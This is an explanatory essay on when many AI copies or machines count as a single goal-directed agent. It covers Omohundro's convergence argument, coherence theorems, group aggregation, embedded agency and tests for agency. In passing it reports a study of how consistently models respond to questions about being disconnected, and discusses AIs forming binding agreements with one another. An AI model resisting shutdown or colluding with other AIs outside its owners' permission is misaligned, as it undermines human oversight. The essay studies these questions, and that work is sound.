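Insights probably come in order, but more agents can still shorten the wait for each one. Suppose each new idea has a 1% chance of working and takes a week to test. One agent needs 100 weeks on average to find an idea that works, while 100 agents testing different ideas need less than two. This advantage shrinks if the agents are copies of one model and keep choosing similar ideas.

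Liang also predicted that AI would be "mediocre at pushing the frontier" of knowledge, which now looks wrong in mathematics. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantages of quantum computers. Liang allowed for exceptions where a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics. In fields without such a check, someone has to work out which of many new ideas are good, and this may take longer than producing them.

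### Tight cores and loose teams

The evidence favours a system with tightly connected cores and looser connections between them. Each train of thought should stay in one building, where its parts can exchange results up to a million times a second. Training can extend over several large sites that synchronise occasionally. Small teams of agents are worth using when a task divides cleanly, the answer is valuable and someone checks the results. For a long chain of dependent steps, one strong agent that argues with itself usually works better.

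Many such agents and teams could work side by side if they mostly exchanged finished work, such as programs, proofs and improved tools. This is the least certain part of the conclusion, because the experiments used small teams and mostly models from 2025. Better training for teamwork could make larger teams worthwhile.

Distance would matter more if AIs came to think much faster than they do now. A message takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world, which would be like 28 hours to a mind that thought a million times as fast as a person. The distant parts of such a mind would have to do a great deal of thinking on their own between messages.

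## Does self-improvement turn any design into a single goal-seeking agent?

Self-improvement would probably make an AI's choices more consistent if the AI already cared about results, but nobody has shown that it would turn every design into a single agent with one goal. A group of AIs could become more like one agent by making binding agreements, which would often benefit its members.

### Omohundro's convergence claim

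Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, argues that one prediction about a system that keeps redesigning itself is fairly safe. "No matter what you start with", he says, whether a neural network or a program that proves theorems, self-improvement will remove irrationalities until the system behaves as an expected-utility maximiser, with one function for its preferences and a separate set of probabilities for its beliefs. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as convergence on a single architecture. If he is right, a collection of AI services with no agent at its core is only a temporary stage.

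His argument has four steps:

1. Everything a system does uses space, time, matter or free energy, which is energy that can do useful work.
2. A system with inconsistent preferences or beliefs can use these up for no benefit, even by its own standards. Omohundro calls this a vulnerability.
3. More resources help with almost any goal, so a system that finds a vulnerability in itself has a reason to remove it.
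4. A system with no vulnerabilities behaves as an expected-utility maximiser.

Evolution also removes vulnerabilities, but only in situations that arise. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its own reflection in a car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Birds would evolve to ignore bumpers only if bumpers were common enough to affect how many offspring the birds had. A self-improving system could look for such weaknesses in advance.

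The same reasoning applies to a system's parts. If an extra chip would add more expected utility in one part than in another, the system should move chips until the gains are equal. This is probably the most important consideration for a distributed system, because parts with separate goals have no common measure for comparing their gains. But the argument assumes the whole system already has a utility function, which is what Omohundro needs to establish.

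### The theorem and the money pump

Step 4 relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between lotteries, each of which gives various outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
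- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if there is some utility function for which it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

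Omohundro saw that an AI with a complicated history might not meet anyone's list of conditions, so he argued from what an agent loses by violating them. Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It starts in Palo Alto with $100 and will pay $1 for any move to a place it prefers.

| Move | Money left |
|---|---|
| Palo Alto to San Francisco | $99 |
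| San Francisco to Berkeley | $98 |
| Berkeley to Palo Alto | $97 |

The agent is back where it started and $3 poorer. After 33 rounds it has $1 left. This is a money pump. No utility function fits the agent's preferences, because Palo Alto would need a higher utility than itself.

Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and also a 60% chance of no rain would pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, and $6 for one worth $10 if it doesn't. It pays $12 and gets back $10 whatever the weather.

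*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's claim, argues that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro accepts that real agents can only be approximately rational. An agent could stop the money pump with a simple rule, such as never paying to return to a place it has just paid to leave. Spending $1,000 on a redesign to prevent an expected loss of $3 would waste resources.

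### Does every behaviour maximise something?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the more basic objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches is a perfect expected-utility maximiser under a function that assigns 1 to every history in which it twitches exactly as its program dictates and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot has no goal in the ordinary sense.

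Even the agent driving in circles around California can count as rational if its utility depends on the whole journey, since it may enjoy paying for that trip. The money pump wastes the agent's money only if the agent cares about where it ends up and how much money it has left.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies to Shah that coherence arguments still create pressure towards pursuing goals, because whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent values and maximising the expected total. This is persuasive for an AI that already cares about results, but it gives the twitching robot no reason to change.

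Omohundro therefore needs the further premise that the AI cares about what happens in the world. The best support for that premise is how people build AI. Developers reward models for completing long tasks, and customers pay for finished work. Shah himself expected people to build goal-directed agents, but he objected that this is a prediction about people and can't be derived from theorems about rational choice.

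Drexler gives examples closer to real software. A system that never acts, or values all outcomes equally, or acts only once, cannot break von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. A translation program that works as a fixed function from one text to another cannot break them either. More knowledge and better reasoning would improve its translations without giving it any preference about what happens afterwards. Drexler also appeals to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. A very intelligent system could therefore have the goal of finishing a small task and stopping.

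This point is strong for translation programs but weaker for agents that work for days, save notes and start other agents. These agents make long series of connected choices, so inconsistency can leave them worse off.

### Rational members, irrational groups

Drexler argues that even if every service were an expected-utility maximiser, the group need not maximise anything. Suppose two AIs can each share their data or keep it private. Each gains 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, it gains nothing and the other gains 4. Each does better by keeping its data private, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3.

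A group can even have circular preferences when none of its members do. Suppose three AIs vote on designs A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If the group paid a fee for each switch that a majority wanted, it would lose money as the traveller does.

This gives such a group a good reason to change its procedures, which partly supports Omohundro. But the change could be as small as voting once and sticking with the result, and the members would still have three different goals.

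Drexler adds that conflict inside a group can be useful. If one service proposes plans and another criticises them, the customer benefits because the critic is not trying to make the plan succeed. Treating competing services as a single agent also overlooks the fact that a customer can consult one without involving the other. He concedes that services could combine into something that behaves like one agent, but calls the case for treating any system of rational agents as one agent "extraordinarily weak".

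### A committee that nobody can exploit

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) points out that a system can avoid every money pump and still have no utility function. For example, suppose a committee of two owns 2 apples and 2 oranges, written (2, 2). One member cares only about apples, the other cares only about oranges, and either can veto a trade.

Someone offers (5, 1) in exchange for everything the committee has. The orange member vetoes the trade. The apple member likewise vetoes an offer of (1, 5). Both allow a trade for (3, 2), because it leaves neither worse off. Since this is true of every trade they allow, no series of trades can leave either member worse off.

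No utility function describes these choices. The committee won't swap (5, 1) for (2, 2) or the reverse, so a utility function would have to assign them equal utility. The committee also won't swap (5, 1) for (3, 2) or the reverse, so those would need equal utility too. Then (3, 2) and (2, 2) would have equal utility, but the committee prefers (3, 2). The committee violates the completeness condition because it has no preference between some options but isn't indifferent between them either.

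Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite number of options, as long as they contain no cycles, although it may need many members. His main real example is a market. Suppose one trader mainly wants peppers, another mainly wants mushrooms, and someone offers the market a large load of peppers in exchange for mushrooms. Whether the market accepts may depend on which trader is richer, even if the prices beforehand were the same in either case.

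The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues more broadly, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse by their own standards than another available one. He mainly disputes completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or value them equally. A person may have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician, and still have none if the lawyer's salary rose by a dollar.

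An agent with such a gap between A and B prefers neither, so it might swap A for B, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent then avoids the loss without filling the gap, and only has to remember its earlier choices.

A commenter on Thornley's post replied that his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, and that the term covers any result linking some way of avoiding self-harm to some kind of consistency. This part of the dispute is mostly about what the term means. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is correct under either definition, but it does not show that a capable agent must have complete preferences.

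### Why the members might act as one

The fruit committee never suffers a sure loss, but it also turns down gains. Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, argues that clever agents would not put up with this. Suppose the committee knows that it will receive one offer, either (5, 1) or (1, 5), with equal probability. If both members keep their vetoes, they stay at (2, 2). If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, they can expect:

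apples: (5 + 1)/2 = 3

oranges: (1 + 5)/2 = 3

Both members do better on average by giving up their vetoes, but the agreement has to be binding. Once the trade to (5, 1) is offered, the orange member would rather veto it and keep 2 oranges than accept it and have 1.

Wentworth changed his mind partly because of Soares's argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) extends that argument to offers that are not equally likely by making the agreement partly random. In the fruit example, suppose (5, 1) is offered 90% of the time and (1, 5) is offered 10% of the time. Accepting both offers would give an average of 4.6 apples but only 1.4 oranges, so the orange member would refuse to sign. The members could instead agree to always accept (1, 5) but accept (5, 1) only one time in nine. Each trade would then happen 10% of the time, and the average would be 2.2 apples and 2.2 oranges.

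Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to keep making such contracts until it acts as a single utility maximiser. They also list several weaknesses in the argument. The members may disagree about which offers are likely, so there may be no contract that they all favour. Bargaining over how to divide the gains may break down. In their model, members plan ahead when they sign a contract but ignore the future when they trade.

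Thornley responded to the last of these. An agent that plans ahead can leave gaps in its preferences and still accept an option it does not prefer when it knows something better will follow. A single agent with gaps could also accept either fruit offer, because a gap leaves it free to accept or refuse. The argument for merging is therefore stronger for separate members with real vetoes than for one agent that cannot rank all its options.

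In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth observes that the pancreas and the thalamus will not start making side deals with each other, and that the world is full of systems that are hard to exploit but still pass up gains. Soares agrees that many present systems are like this, but expects AIs powerful enough to be dangerous to take the gains. AIs might also find it easier than people do to make binding agreements, if they can inspect one another's code. AIs that belong to rival companies would probably also need their owners' permission.

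### What goal would a merged group have?

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group's goal must relate to its members' goals. He assumed that:

- each member maximises expected utility;
- the group also maximises expected utility;
- they all use the same probabilities;
- whenever every member is indifferent between two options, the group is too.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

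group utility = w₁ × (utility of member 1) + w₂ × (utility of member 2) + ...

If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, it can use positive weights.

The fruit example shows why the formula is a sum. Suppose each member's utility is the number of its favourite fruit. Both members consider a coin toss between (5, 1) and (1, 5) as good as a certain (3, 3), so the group must as well. An expected-utility maximiser values a coin toss at the average of the values of its two results, so the group's value for (3, 3) must be halfway between its values for (5, 1) and (1, 5). The same has to hold for every other gamble, and a weighted sum has this property.

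Let the weight on apples be w and the weight on oranges 1 − w. The group then values (2, 2) at 2, (5, 1) at 1 + 4w, and (1, 5) at 5 − 4w. It accepts (5, 1) if w is above 1/4 and (1, 5) if w is below 3/4, so it accepts both at any weight in between. The theorem does not determine which weight is right, and the members' utilities can't either, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Soares acknowledges that agents would also need some shared idea of a fair bargain.

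Harsanyi assumed that the group maximises expected utility, so his theorem cannot show that groups will come to do so. The economist Peter Diamond questioned this assumption in 1967. If two members both want an indivisible prize, a group that weights them equally is indifferent between tossing a coin for it and giving it to one of them. Many people would consider the coin toss fairer.

Shared probabilities are also a strong assumption. Later economists found that when members differ in both their beliefs and their values, generally no way of combining those beliefs and values respects everything the members agree on. The fast links Good imagined between machines could reduce disagreement about probabilities, but the machines would still have to bargain over the weights.

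The theory makes fairly definite predictions about AIs that care about results, can change themselves easily, and can make binding agreements. They should stop paying for series of trades that leave them where they started, refuse combinations of bets that are certain to lose overall, and give up vetoes that leave everyone worse off. An agreement would also have to survive later redesigns, which is as hard as preserving any other goal.

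None of these theorems predicts what the goal will be, how far into the future it will extend, or where decisions will happen. Thousands of AIs on different continents could use the same weighted sum while each made its own decisions with its own information. Such a group would have one set of goals but no central decision-maker, so it would only partly fit the usual picture of a single agent.

### Do more capable models act more coherently?

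The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure different things. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models are when they make mistakes. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have the same average squared error, but only the first makes the same error every time. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

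The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This also held when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though both groups were about equally accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt, whereas an agent with a settled goal of staying switched on would probably respond more consistently.

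Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, variance came to account for most of the error, even though they were trained to act like optimisers.

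Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that this conclusion doesn't follow from the experiments, and that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is very different from the ordinary one.

The second objection matters because error-incoherence is the ratio of variance to total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, even though the larger model's variance is half as large. A model can therefore improve on both bias and variance and still count as more incoherent.

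Other critics question what the measure detects. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the particular models tested.

Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduced error-incoherence. If the larger model in the example averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 2 to 0.5 while its squared bias stayed at 1, so its error-incoherence would fall from 67% to 33%. By this measure, a group of copies can be more coherent than any one of them, though it will still make the mistakes they all share.

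A more direct test of Omohundro's claim is to look for circular preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices contained fewer cycles and fitted a utility function better. Omohundro would expect this trend, but the models became more consistent because people trained larger ones, not because the models found and removed their own vulnerabilities. A model's answers to survey questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

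Models' progress on long tasks is another reason to expect greater consistency. A reader commenting on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed to METR's tests, in which models have completed increasingly long tasks. Such tasks require very steady work, because a single mistake can ruin everything that follows. But people choose these tasks, and a model that works steadily towards one assigned goal may later work just as steadily towards a conflicting one.

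## When do many machines count as one agent?

Many machines count as one agent when treating them as one is the best way to predict what they will do. The same machines can be one agent for some purposes and a thousand for others. I. J. Good called the number of closely linked machines a matter of definition. That is right only if every way of counting them leads to the same predictions.

Suppose a researcher wants to speed up a program that trains AI models. She gives the task to a system with 1,000 copies of a language model and a coordinating program, which is ordinary software that divides the code among the copies. The copies record their attempts in a shared memory. When a copy proposes a change, the coordinating program tests it and keeps it if the training program still works and runs faster. This might be one agent or 1,000, and the researcher might or might not be part of it.

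### What the standard model assumes

In the standard model, an agent is like someone playing a video game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the player Alexei. The model makes four assumptions about him:

- There is a fixed boundary between Alexei and the game.
- He has one stream of observations and actions. He sees a picture, presses a button, and sees another picture.
- He has one lasting goal, because nothing in the game can reach his brain and change what he wants.
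- He is larger than the game. He can hold all of it in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing.

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, works in the same way. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits. An environment whose program is ten bits longer therefore counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. But no program can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI itself.

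A real AI is more like Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material. None of the four assumptions holds for her.

| What an AI does | Assumption that fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites itself | One lasting goal | Tomorrow's version may not want what today's version wants |
| Copies itself | A fixed boundary | One copy's choice may settle what the others choose |
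| Spreads across machines | One stream of observations and actions | Each part sees and does different things at different times |
| Predicts a world that contains it | A reasoner larger than its world | It would need a complete model of itself and of everything else |

Two AIs deciding whether to share their data can each do better by keeping it private, although both would gain if both shared. If they are copies with the same code and the same experiences, they will make the same choice. Both will keep their data private if each treats the other's choice as fixed, but both will share if each thinks it is choosing for both. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the choice depends on where a copy draws the boundary around "yourself".

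An agent inside its own world can also go wrong when it considers actions it will not take. Suppose an agent wants as much money as possible and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs of how much each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that the $5 brings more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If the agent proved this, it would take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The agent can therefore prove that the statement would be true if it were provable. By Löb's theorem, this means it can prove the statement itself, so with enough time to search it takes the $5.

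In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) formalised common claims about how AIXI fails when it is part of its own world, and proved that such failures occur. They worked mainly with a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

The parts of an AI may have different goals. An AI that builds houses might start a smaller agent to build the stairs. If that agent cares only about stairs, it may take wood needed for the walls. But if it cares about the whole house, the AI has gained little by dividing the job. Demski and Garrabrant would like the smaller agent to care about stairs only as part of a house, but nobody knows how to arrange this in general.

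These problems show that the best mathematical theory of agents assumes an agent's boundary is given in advance, so it cannot be used to work out how many agents a system contains. They do not show that an AI inside its world must act foolishly, because people live inside their world too, and most of them would take the $10.

### Can behaviour reveal an agent?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat something as an agent when this helps us predict it. He called this the intentional stance. We work out what the thing should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

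Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it turns on the heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "it wants the room to be warm". The network inside DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe by its goal. A full mechanical description would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot.

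Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They call something a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is pursuing some goal, and D is its probability if the system is following a rule.

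They tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation was that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The device explanation was that its next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as likely as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was more than 200 million times as likely. The triangle did not need to be efficient to count as an agent. It once took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the agent explanation was still nearly 100,000 times as likely.

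In another run, the triangle changed its target halfway. The test classified it as an agent if the calculation allowed goals to change, and as a device otherwise. An AI whose goals shifted during a redesign might therefore pass or fail depending on whether the observer expected its goals to last. Someone also has to specify in advance which inputs and outputs belong to the system, so the test assumes a fixed boundary, as the standard model does.

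### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Judged only by what it does, the rock is perfect at stopping water, but it isn't trying to stop anything. The paper criticises Orseau and colleagues' test for missing this difference.

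Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and 25% of the time it slips the wrong way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 30%

The mouse is an agent because it adapts when its surroundings change. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse will go left once it has had time to learn this. It will also change direction if the ice starts making it slip the wrong way most of the time.

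More experiments can separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so being in the right square is only a means. It would still respond to changes in where the cheese was, even if getting the cheese led to nothing else, so the cheese is its goal.

This test has some odd results. A thermostat fails it, but the thermostat and its designers together pass. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, but the designers would have built the thermostat differently for such a heater. Similarly, an AI that learns by trial and error usually counts as an agent only together with its training, because its behaviour is fixed once training stops. Language models may be an exception because, although their weights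 are fixed too, they can often change their plans after reading that a tool now works differently, much as a person would.

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the causal model is. One common design for learning systems has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. A detailed model therefore has two agents with different goals. A model that leaves out the critic's predictions has one agent, whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models. They reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

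Kenton and colleagues' method has trouble distinguishing agents that share a goal. When a human and a robot had the same goal, it assigned all their decisions to a single agent. They consider this a mistake and suggest that looking at what each party can remember might help to separate them. For now, the method could count a thousand cooperating AIs as one agent just because they share a goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the test for giving different answers about essentially the same causal model. The mouse counts as an agent only if the model includes separate variables for the rules that govern its behaviour and its surroundings. The paper proposes measuring the degree of goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts behaviour. This seems better suited to groups of AIs, which may be only loosely organised around a goal.

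### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every test for agency depends on a frame, the set of choices an observer makes before examining a system. On a common definition, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They claim that each of these properties depends on the frame.

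An observer could say that a person feeling their way with a stick ends at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether a system causes its own actions also depends on which causes the observer includes. An observer can assign a goal to anything, and could even describe a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C as having the goal of 20°C. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if its rule has to change.

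This is a good argument that someone has to choose a frame, but a weaker argument that the choice is "arbitrary," as Abel and colleagues call it. Speed also depends on a frame, yet observers in different frames agree about whether two cars collide. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains most, which would rule out attributing goals to broken thermostats. They also acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and has no formal proof.

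### How a group can hold a view that most of its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit apply a standard like Dennett's to groups. They count a company or a court as an agent if treating it as one better explains and predicts its behaviour. They argue that some groups meet this standard, and that nobody can simply infer such a group's views from those of its members.

Suppose three of the copies have to decide whether to adopt some new code. They will adopt it only if it is both faster and correct.

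| | Is it faster? | Is it correct? | Is it both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Copy 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy's views are consistent, but the majority views contradict one another. Most copies think the code is faster, most think it is correct, and most think it isn't both. To act on its views, the group has to resolve this contradiction by accepting a view that most copies reject. It could vote separately on speed and correctness and adopt the code, although only one copy thinks it should. Or it could vote on whether the code is both and reject it, but it would then have to give up the majority view about speed or correctness.

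A majority can also support a conclusion while rejecting each reason for it. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit describes three judges who must grant a retrial if an earlier trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but only one accepts each ground.

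List and Pettit proved that no rule can guarantee consistent views for a group if it counts all members equally and settles each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. If each copy is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of views about speed and correctness, three copies will get the result in the table about 9% of the time. With very many copies, this rises to about 25%. Real copies of one model would probably agree more than this assumes, but they could still split if they had seen different evidence.

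Some philosophers object that List and Pettit's account hides what the members are doing. Suppose the group votes separately on whether the code is faster and whether it is correct. Copy 2 thinks the code is faster but incorrect, so it doesn't want the group to adopt it. Copy 2 can get the code rejected by voting that it is not faster. Anyone who treats the group as one mind will conclude that the group believes the code is not faster, and will miss that copy 2 voted against its own belief to block the code.

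This objection is strong when members have different aims and can predict how a vote will go, but weaker when they share an aim, as copies working on the same task might. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* draws a direct parallel between organised groups and AI systems, since both can be goal-directed agents without being human. A large team of AIs could be an agent both as an organised group and as an AI system.

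### An agent in separate pieces

Tests for agency usually start with a whole system. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas start instead with four things that an agent needs, and point out that different systems could supply them:

- goals, or what it is trying to achieve;
- planning, the ability to choose actions that would achieve them;
- knowledge of its situation;
- the ability to act.

Goals, knowledge, planning and action often come from different parties. Someone who consults a career coach supplies the goal, the knowledge and the action, but gets much of the planning from the coach. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goal, which came from the person who died. A company is a legal entity with an aim, and it relies on its directors to plan.

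AI makes such divisions easier. A language model can suggest a plan for almost any written goal, and a mapping program can plan a route without having the goal of reaching the destination. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas do not claim that every combination would be easy to build or work well. A model good enough to plan for any purpose might acquire goals during training, and moving knowledge between the pieces takes time. Their proposal mainly shows that a system may pursue a goal even if no part of it would count as an agent on its own.

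### Which AI is the individual?

Pando is a grove of about 47,000 aspen trees in Utah, all genetically identical and all growing from one root system. Cutting down one tree does not kill the others, yet many biologists regard the grove as a single organism. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, uses it in *The Pando Problem* to argue that our idea of an individual comes from people and fits AI badly. A person's body, memories and character stay together. In AI they can come apart, so the individual might be any of these:

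- one conversation, with its own record of what has happened;
- a model, meaning everything that runs on the same weights;
- a family of models that keeps its name and manner from one version to the next;
- a character, which developers could probably train a different model to imitate;
- all leading AIs together, since they learn from similar data in similar ways.

The same weights can also produce several characters. Kulveit suggests an experiment to show how much it matters what we count as one agent. A person holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence, with a point for each hit. It is easy to stage a fight but very hard to have a real one, because the same brain controls both hands. Someone who counted the hands as two players would wrongly predict a real fight.

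Two copies of a model are more separate than a person's two hands, because neither copy has direct access to the other's computations. They may still behave alike without communicating. If one copy predicts that the other will reason the same way, it can use its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

AIs can also be grouped by whether they are trained on a shared reward. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* describes two copies of one GPT model that work on different parts of a mathematical problem and get a reward only for the combined result. They share weights and a reward, but not their thoughts. Claude and GPT have different weights, but they could take turns in one conversation and share a reward. A shared reward gives each model a reason to help the other, which shared weights alone do not.

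This question will also arise in law. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that a "single" AI agent often already consists of several running copies of more than one model. When such an agent causes harm, a court has to decide which AI did it.

### Agents made of agents

A good theory might describe the copies and the whole system in the same terms. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit argues that such a theory must treat the whole as the same type of thing as its parts, so that the whole can be part of something larger. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract would not be enough, because a contract isn't an agent. He knows of no mathematics that meets this requirement.

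Ngo has proposed a candidate, coalitional agency, in which every agent consists of smaller agents that both compete and cooperate, and those consist of smaller ones still. Under the usual theory, a group of expected-utility maximisers should adopt a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Ngo objects that the members usually have to rely on one another's reports of their utilities, so a member that exaggerates how much it wants something will get more of it.

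He therefore looks for procedures that work even if everyone is selfish. The familiar example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut and the other choose. The person who cuts does best by making the pieces equal, and neither has to trust the other.

Ngo suggests that the members of a collective agent use different procedures to settle its beliefs, plans and goals. They would bet on claims, and the market prices would be the whole agent's beliefs. If a bet that pays $1 when a claim is true sells for 70 cents, the agent gives the claim a 70% chance. Members would bid for the right to carry out plans, and they would vote on the agent's goals.

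Ngo favours deciding the vote by drawing one ballot at random. Suppose there are two members with one ballot each, and each values its own favourite at 10, the other's favourite at 0, and a compromise at 7. Each can expect 5 if both vote for their favourites and 7 if both vote for the compromise, so they have a reason to make a deal. But a member that breaks the deal while the other keeps it can expect 8.5, because it gets its favourite half the time and the compromise the other half. The vote therefore encourages deals but doesn't stop members from breaking them, so they still need some way to bind themselves.

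Ngo presents these ideas as half-formed, and nobody has shown that bargaining agents would arrive at such a system. Critics also doubt that it would be stable, since a coalition could hand power to one of its members. One reply is that countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. Coalitional agency is still mostly a plan for future work. It is useful now mainly because it treats conflict within an agent as something to explain, while the standard model leaves such conflict out.

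### Counting the agents in the researcher's system

The tests and theories give different answers for the 1,000 copies, the coordinating program, the shared memory and the researcher.

| Approach | What counts as an agent |
|---|---|
| Intentional stance | The whole system, for predicting how fast the training program will become; one copy, for predicting its next edit |
| Agent or device | Any part that a goal predicts better than a rule does, so probably the copies and the whole, but not the coordinating program |
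| Causal test | Each copy that would respond if its edits had different effects, though a shared goal may merge them all into one |
| Observer's frame | Nothing, until the observer chooses a frame |
| Group agency | The whole system, if it keeps its views consistent and acts on them |
| Separate pieces | The system and the researcher together, because the goal comes from her |
| AI individuality | 1,000 running copies, one model or one character |
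| Coalitional agency | A coalition, if the copies have different goals to bargain over |

Some of these disagreements are only about words. It makes sense to include the researcher because the system would have no task without her, but also to leave her out because the system will carry on overnight while she is asleep. Either way, we would expect the work to continue until morning and the researcher to be able to change the task when she returns, so Good's remark seems right here.

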